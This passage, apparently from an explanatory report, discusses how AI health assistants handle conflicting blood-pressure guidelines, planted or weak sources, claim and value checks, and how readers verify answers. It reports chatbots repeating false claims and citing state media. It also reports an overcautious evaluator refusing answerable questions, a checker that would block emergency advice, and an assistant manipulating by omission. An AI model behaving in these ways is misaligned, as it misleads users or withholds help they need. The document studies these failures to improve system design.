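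Even the easier check needs human confirmation. Fortune reports that GPTZero puts its tool's accuracy at more than 99%. Suppose a conference has 5,000 papers with 40 references each, and a tool wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones. The tool would raise about 2,000 false alarms, which could easily outnumber the invented references. Web pages are harder to check because they move, disappear or get new titles, so a failed search doesn't prove that the author made the page up.

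### When two good sources disagree

The health assistant has so far used only the US guideline. The European Society of Hypertension guideline (Mancia, Kreutz and colleagues, 2023) starts grade 1 hypertension at 140/90 and grade 2 at 160/100. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses nearly the same limits but calls the categories stages. The table applies to measurements in a clinic.

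| Guideline | 150/95 | 135/85 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | Stage 2 hypertension | Stage 1 hypertension |
| European Society of Hypertension, 2023 | Grade 1 hypertension | High-normal |
| NICE, England | Stage 1 hypertension | Below the threshold for hypertension |

For a reading of 150/95, the three guidelines differ mostly in terminology. All of them classify a confirmed average at that level as hypertension, and none supports a diagnosis from this one reading. For 135/85, they disagree about the diagnosis itself, because the same person has hypertension under the US guideline but not under the UK one.

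Because the US and England name the stages differently, a true statement can look false. Earlier, a user told the assistant that a pharmacist had called 150/95 "stage 1". A pharmacist in England would have had good reason to use that label. An assistant that has only the US table would call it a mistake, and an entailment check against the table would give the same result. The assistant should ask where the person lives before accepting or rejecting the label.

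The stage also depends on whether the reading was taken at home or in a clinic. Blood pressure tends to be lower at home, so NICE uses lower limits for home averages. Its stage 2 limit for a home average is 150/95, and the same numbers can fall into a different stage if they were measured in a clinic.

An operator can settle such conflicts in four ways.

When sources conflict, the system can use the more authoritative one. This works well when a guideline contradicts a magazine column, but it can't settle a disagreement between two respected medical bodies.

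A system that chooses between sources by date uses the newest one. This is right for two editions of the same guideline, since the 2025 US edition replaced the one from 2017, but wrong for guidelines from different regions, because a new American guideline doesn't replace a European one.

The system uses the guideline that doctors follow where the person lives, so the person gets the same terms that their own doctor will use. However, the system has to know the person's location. If it guessed from their language, it would give an English speaker in Dublin the American categories.

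When two guidelines disagree, the system can report both, naming each one and what it says. This avoids choosing the wrong one but makes the answer longer, and seeing one reading labelled two ways may worry someone who only wanted to know whether to see a doctor.

It seems best for a health assistant to choose a guideline by the reader's location first, and then by date if the same body has published several editions. If the location is unknown, the assistant can report both classifications: "Under the US guideline, 150/95 is stage 2. Under the European Society of Hypertension guideline, it is grade 1. Both recommend repeated measurements before a diagnosis." Because these statements name their guidelines, they are true wherever the reader lives, unlike "150/95 is stage 2" on its own.

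### Planted and low-quality pages

A search engine ranks pages by how well they match a question and by signs of quality such as links from other sites. A high rank doesn't establish that a page is true. New rumors are especially hard to handle. For the first hours or days, the pages that match best may all come from the people spreading the rumor, because reputable outlets haven't written about it yet. Propagandists can also put the same story on many sites, so a search returns several pages that appear to agree.

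NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. In January 2026 it tested 11 leading chatbots on ten false claims spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Because NewsGuard deliberately chose claims of this kind, the rate applies to questions about them, not to questions in general.

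An AI tool's answers can change quickly as new sources appear. In late October 2026, a video, probably altered with AI, made a false accusation against a Texas candidate in the midterms. UA.News reports that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the accusation when NewsGuard tested them. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, the same tools cited the fact-checkers instead. Microsoft said that reliable information had been lacking at the time of the first test.

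Full Fact saw the same pattern in an earlier trial, in which it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Some models began giving the correct answer within days, often citing Full Fact's articles, but others kept giving the wrong answer after a correction was available. One answer linked to fake news articles as evidence.

Weak sources are a broader problem than planted ones. In May 2026 Forum AI published results from asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. The chatbots cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times in 35% of their answers on foreign policy, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The share was 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. Such a citation isn't always a fault, since an answer can reasonably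 cite Global Times for the Chinese government's position, though it is a poor source for whether that position is right.

Forum AI also reported that the answers that looked most professional, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. If this is correct, readers who judge answers by their citations will trust the ones most likely to be wrong. The company graded the answers with its own AI model, which it built with advice from experts. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, and the other three developers did not comment.

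### What better source handling can repair

The most direct fix is to rank sources by quality. An operator can list the approved sites for each kind of question and search those first. This works well for questions about public services, because one official page usually has the answer. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested leading models on more than 22,000 synthetic questions, such as how to apply for a benefit, and matched each question to an authoritative answer from the government's website. An assistant for such questions could search that website first.

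Official pages contain mistakes too. For example, the American College of Cardiology's news release left "less than" out of the elevated category. A ranking of sources should therefore place the guideline itself above any summary of it, even one from the guideline's publisher.

Dating sources partly solves the problem of old facts, but the system has to record the right date. A magazine article from 2026 may repeat the treatment threshold from 2017, and a system that sorts by publication date will place it above the 2025 guideline. It helps to store which edition of its source a page relies on and whether a later edition has replaced it. The assistant needs to search again each time for facts that change without notice, such as who is prime minister. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, has asked AI companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for these facts.

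Cross-checking means looking for a second source, and it helps only if the second source is independent. Suppose a page makes a certain claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Finding the claim on one page then multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.8/0.2, or 4. With *n* independent pages:

odds after = odds before × 4ⁿ

If a claim starts at even odds and each independent page supporting it multiplies the odds by four, three such pages raise them to 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. If the second and third pages copied the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, however many copies the search finds.

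A majority vote among pages can even make things worse. If nine pages repeat the old treatment threshold and one gives the new one, the old threshold wins. All nine pages go back to a single document from 2017, so they aren't independent judgments about current treatment.

Invented material spreads in the same way. According to The Decoder, GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, calls errors that people and AI systems pick up from a respected report and repeat "secondary hallucinations". Another consulting firm, EY Canada, published a report on loyalty scheme fraud with mostly invented citations, and GPTZero found it turning up in newspapers. RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* states that ChatGPT and Gemini now present the false case studies from the KPMG report as fact, but gives no test results to support this.

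A system can look for signs of copying before it counts sources. It can trace each page's references back to the origin, compare the wording, and treat copies of a syndicated article as one source. A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct figure, because two writers are unlikely to make the same misprint independently.

Good evidence can greatly improve a model's fact-checking. Researchers from Stanford and other universities asked 15 models to predict how PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, had rated more than 6,000 political claims, using six labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The F1 score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 when the models had curated evidence, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

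That evidence came from PolitiFact's own work, so people had already investigated each claim and the models mainly had to read the result. The experiment shows that models can use a good source when they have one, but not how they would do on a claim that nobody has investigated yet. For such a claim, the system has no reliable page to rank first, and the assistant should tell the user that it found no trustworthy report confirming or refuting it.

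## Using both checks in one system

A system can run a value check and a claim check on the same draft. The two checks need different reference material, and usually different people to keep it up to date.

| | Value check | Claim check |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question, the draft and the operator's rules | The draft's claims and the retrieved passages, with their dates and editions |
| Output | "Approve" or "violation", with the rule that the draft breaks | "Supported", "contradicted" or "not found" for each claim, with the passage |
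| Reference material | A rulebook | A collection of sources |
| Who maintains it | The operator's managers and lawyers | People who know the subject, such as clinicians |
| When it needs an update | The service, its policy or the law changes | A source gets a new edition or a correction |

When the US blood pressure guideline changed in August 2025, a rule against diagnosis needed no update, but a document collection that still held the 2017 edition was out of date. One person may be able to reread a short rulebook every month, but a collection of thousands of documents is too large for that, so each source needs a named owner and a review date. Retrieved text is data, and nothing in it may change the operator's rules.

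### The four drafts

The claim check compares each draft about the 150/95 reading with the guideline's table and its passage on repeated readings.

| Draft | Value check | Claim check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 150/95 is in the stage 2 range, but one reading cannot show whether you have it | Approve | Supported | The person receives it |
| B: You have stage 2 hypertension | Violation | Not found | Both checks stop it |
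| C: 150/95 is in the stage 1 range, but one reading cannot show whether you have it | Approve | Contradicted | Only the claim check stops it |
| D: You have stage 1 hypertension | Violation | Not found | Both checks stop it |

The result for draft D is "not found" even though 150/95 is in the stage 2 range. Someone whose average is in the stage 1 range can have a single reading of 150/95, so the guideline doesn't contradict the diagnosis.

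The claim check alone stops drafts B, C and D here, but the value check would matter in two other cases. If the person pasted in a clinic letter that gives an average of 150/95 over two visits, the letter and the guideline together would support draft B, and only the value check would stop it. If the operator flagged "not found" claims instead of deleting them, draft B would reach the person with a warning label unless the value check stopped it.

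Neither check reliably catches an omission, such as the loss of draft A's warning about single readings. The operator can add a rule that any mention of a category must come with that warning.

### Checking facts again after a rewrite

Some value checkers trigger a rewrite, as the later version of SAFi does when a draft scores too low. Suppose draft A has passed the claim check, and the value check then requires a more reassuring tone. The model rewrites the draft as "150/95 is only slightly high, so there is no hurry to see anyone." This version contains two new claims that the claim check hasn't covered.

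The opposite can also happen. To repair a contradicted claim, the system may insert the guideline's own wording, which could include advice on medication that the operator forbids. It is therefore not enough to put one check permanently last. Both have to pass the same final text:

1. Run the value check on the draft.
2. Run the claim check on the same text.
3. If either check fails, rewrite the draft and return to step 1.
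4. If both pass, send the text without further edits.
5. If two rewrites have failed, abstain.

The system needs a limit on rewrites because a change made to pass one check can undo a change made to pass the other. If each rewrite independently has a 70% chance of passing both checks, 9% of the drafts that failed at first will still fail after two rewrites.

Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues measured how often self-critique changes a right answer into a wrong one (*Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, 2025). In their method, a model answers as a helpful assistant, criticizes that answer as an evaluator, and then gives a final answer, in a single run. Three versions gave the evaluator legal, ethical or psychological guidelines, and a control version gave it none. The researchers tested all four versions on six models, with 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions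 and 1,100 about social stereotypes.

In reported results for one model, Gemma 3 27B, the same critique from a psychological evaluator instructed to be skeptical raised truthfulness by 6.12 percentage points and lowered contextual reasoning on the bias test by 6.10 points. On the truthfulness test, 75 wrong answers became right and 25 right answers became wrong. On the bias test, 59 became right and 126 became wrong, 122 of them by changing to "cannot be determined". In one case, the text described a neighbor as an engineer at a large technology company. The model first named that neighbor as the developer, which was the expected answer, then withdrew it because not all engineers are developers.

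This was the most extreme result. Llama 4 Maverick improved on both tests with every evaluator, so the trade-off is not general. Across all 24 combinations of model and evaluator, critique corrected 552 wrong answers on the truthfulness test but made 151 right answers wrong. Those new errors are a good reason to repeat the claim check after critique. The evaluators had no sources to consult. The questions were also multiple choice, so the study can't show how often a free rewrite adds an invented claim.

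Critique had a much larger effect on conduct. With the ethical evaluator, the share of harmful requests that succeeded against DeepSeek-V3 fell from 73.1% to 9.1%, as graded by GPT-5.

### Grounding rules that software can enforce

An operator can write some grounding duties as rules for ordinary code to apply.

| Rule | What the code tests | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| No figure without a citation | Every number has a source label in its sentence | A citation that does not support the figure |
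| Cite only retrieved passages | Every label matches a passage in the prompt | A label for the wrong passage |
| Use only current editions | The source's record lists no later edition | A source whose record is out of date |
| Abstain when no passage supports an answer | The claim check has marked the answer's main claim as supported | A mistake by the claim check |

The last rule depends on a model's verdict, but code determines what happens next, so a verdict of "not found" stands however persuasive the draft is. The first rule needs an exception for figures the user supplies, such as the 150/95 in the question.

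Rules like these can make answers less informative, because the easiest way for a model to obey "no figure without a citation" is to leave the figure out and write "quite high". An operator who introduces such a rule should count how many answers lose their figures as a result.

### When the checks conflict

The two checks can disagree because one of them has made a mistake or because two aims conflict. Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, suggest asking whether better measurement would resolve the disagreement. If so, engineers should fix the measurement; otherwise, someone has to decide which value comes first and record the decision. Their example of a real conflict comes from medical counseling, where a model can give a risk estimate bluntly or frame the same facts to reduce distress. The proposal is conceptual, and its small benchmark tests only whether a system follows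 the procedure.

The clinic letter can produce either kind of conflict. If the value check blocks "the average in your letter is in the stage 2 range", it may have misclassified a range as a diagnosis, and the operator can correct this with clearer examples. If it blocks "you have stage 2 hypertension", it is working as intended, even though the claim now has support. The rule should take priority here because an operator can have good reasons to leave diagnosis to clinicians. But a rule should decide only whether a claim appears, and the assistant should never replace a blocked claim with a false one, such as "your readings are fine". Hughes and Nguyen also want systems to disclose important trade-offs, so the assistant should tell the person that it isn't allowed to diagnose.

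A different conflict arises when the person asks how much their blood pressure raises their own stroke risk, but the search finds nothing that applies to them. A confident estimate would seem more helpful than an abstention, and a weighted score can favor it. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.5, kindness 0.3 and support from sources 0.2, and each gets a score of 1 or −1. A kind but unsupported estimate scores 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.6, while a kind abstention scores −0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.

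To prevent this, the operator can send only drafts whose factual claims all have support, and use the score only to choose between those drafts. An abstention can still be helpful if it includes the supported claims and explains what a clinician would need to know to estimate the risk.

An overly cautious checker can block claims that people need. Blood pressure above 180/120 with chest pain can be an emergency, and a checker that blocks anything like medical advice would also block "call an ambulance". The skeptical evaluator in the study by Li-Chen and colleagues made a similar mistake when it answered "cannot be determined" although the text contained the answer. These errors are easy to miss because users who get a refusal rarely learn what the system withheld. Operators can find them by reviewing a random sample of blocked drafts. For emergencies, they can write an exception to the rules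 and have a clinician approve the wording in advance.

### What readers do with an answer

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on how people respond to false answers from AI systems, with a focus on those that organizations provide. They separate three things that studies often conflate:

- **Skepticism** is recognizing that an answer may be wrong or need checking.
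- **Verification** is checking it against another source. A person can try this and still miss the error.
- **Reliance** is letting the answer affect a decision.

A person could doubt draft C, look up the guideline, misread the table and put off seeing a doctor. Someone else could believe draft C completely but see a doctor anyway because of a family history of strokes. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, and few measured skepticism directly.

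In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did.

Records of actual behavior show much less checking. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked on a cited source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, the generated summary Google places above its search results. The data come from a panel of users in 2025, and the count included only the first three sources in each summary.

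The rates are higher in experiments, where people know that researchers are studying them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants asked a chatbot their own questions and checked the citations in 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%. Checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation to see the web address. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tracked clicks by 308 people on four questions each. They clicked on a source in about 26% of cases, and 189 of them never did. Answers were more often correct when people clicked, though careful people may also be more likely to click. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) tested nine systems with 12 students. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, about 12%, and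 satisfaction was high for most of the systems.

Citations can affect readers who don't open them. Ding and colleagues found that citations increased trust in an answer even when they were random links from other people's questions, although valid ones increased it more. This trust is a problem when the answer is wrong. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined AI Overviews for 3,611 health questions and found inaccurate or misleading information in about a fifth of them. In a separate experiment, *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), participants gave fewer correct answers to health questions when the AI Overview was wrong.

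General warnings do little to help. Blanchard and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, descriptions of where a system tends to fail did help people detect errors.

Confidence labels are also easy to misread. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer. In their experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and sources slightly changed first impressions of a chatbot, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Participants were skeptical of medical answers whatever the label.

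Where sources appear on the screen may also matter. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) tested four layouts on 372 people who wrote short essays with a chatbot's help. When answers had many citations, people who saw each source beside the relevant text showed more critical thinking than those with other layouts. But every participant had to cite at least four sources, so the study can't show whether people would open them by choice.

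Operators should assume that most readers will not open the sources, so the system has to check the claims before it sends the answer. It can also make checking easier for readers by showing the guideline's table next to the claim about 150/95. Asking the person a specific question, such as "Is this an average of several readings?", is likely to be more useful than a general warning, because only they can answer it.

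Even a correct answer may not lead to a good decision. In a trial that Blanchard and colleagues describe, three older models working on their own identified relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual resources.

### Accuracy as a legal duty in the EU

EU law treats accuracy as a separate duty from telling people they are dealing with an AI system. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, organizations must keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct or erase errors. This can cover a model's false statements about a person. Li and colleagues mention a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself and was falsely told that he had murdered his children. They also report that Sweden's data protection authority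 treats the accuracy principle as a practical tool against hallucination, with measures such as retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review.

A false diagnosis of an identifiable user could therefore raise a question under the GDPR. A wrong range for stage 2 hypertension is not personal data, so this duty would not cover it. The EU's AI Act instead sets a standard for the system itself. Once the relevant rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. A general health information assistant will not necessarily count as high-risk.

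Li and colleagues argue that regulators rely too heavily on accuracy. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which people are less likely to check a system that seems more reliable, so its remaining errors are more likely to mislead them. This partly fits Ding and colleagues' finding that people checked citations less often when they trusted an answer more. But a more accurate system can still mislead fewer people. Suppose one system is wrong in 10% of its answers and readers catch 30% of the errors, while another is wrong in 2% and readers catch only 5%. The first misleads readers in 7% of answers and the second in 1.9%.

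Their other criticism is harder to answer, because a system can manipulate people without stating anything false. Suppose a company sells blood pressure monitors, and its assistant accurately describes the monitor's benefits but never mentions that a local pharmacy offers free checks. Every sentence would pass a claim check. To stop such an answer, the value check would need a rule requiring the assistant to mention free alternatives.
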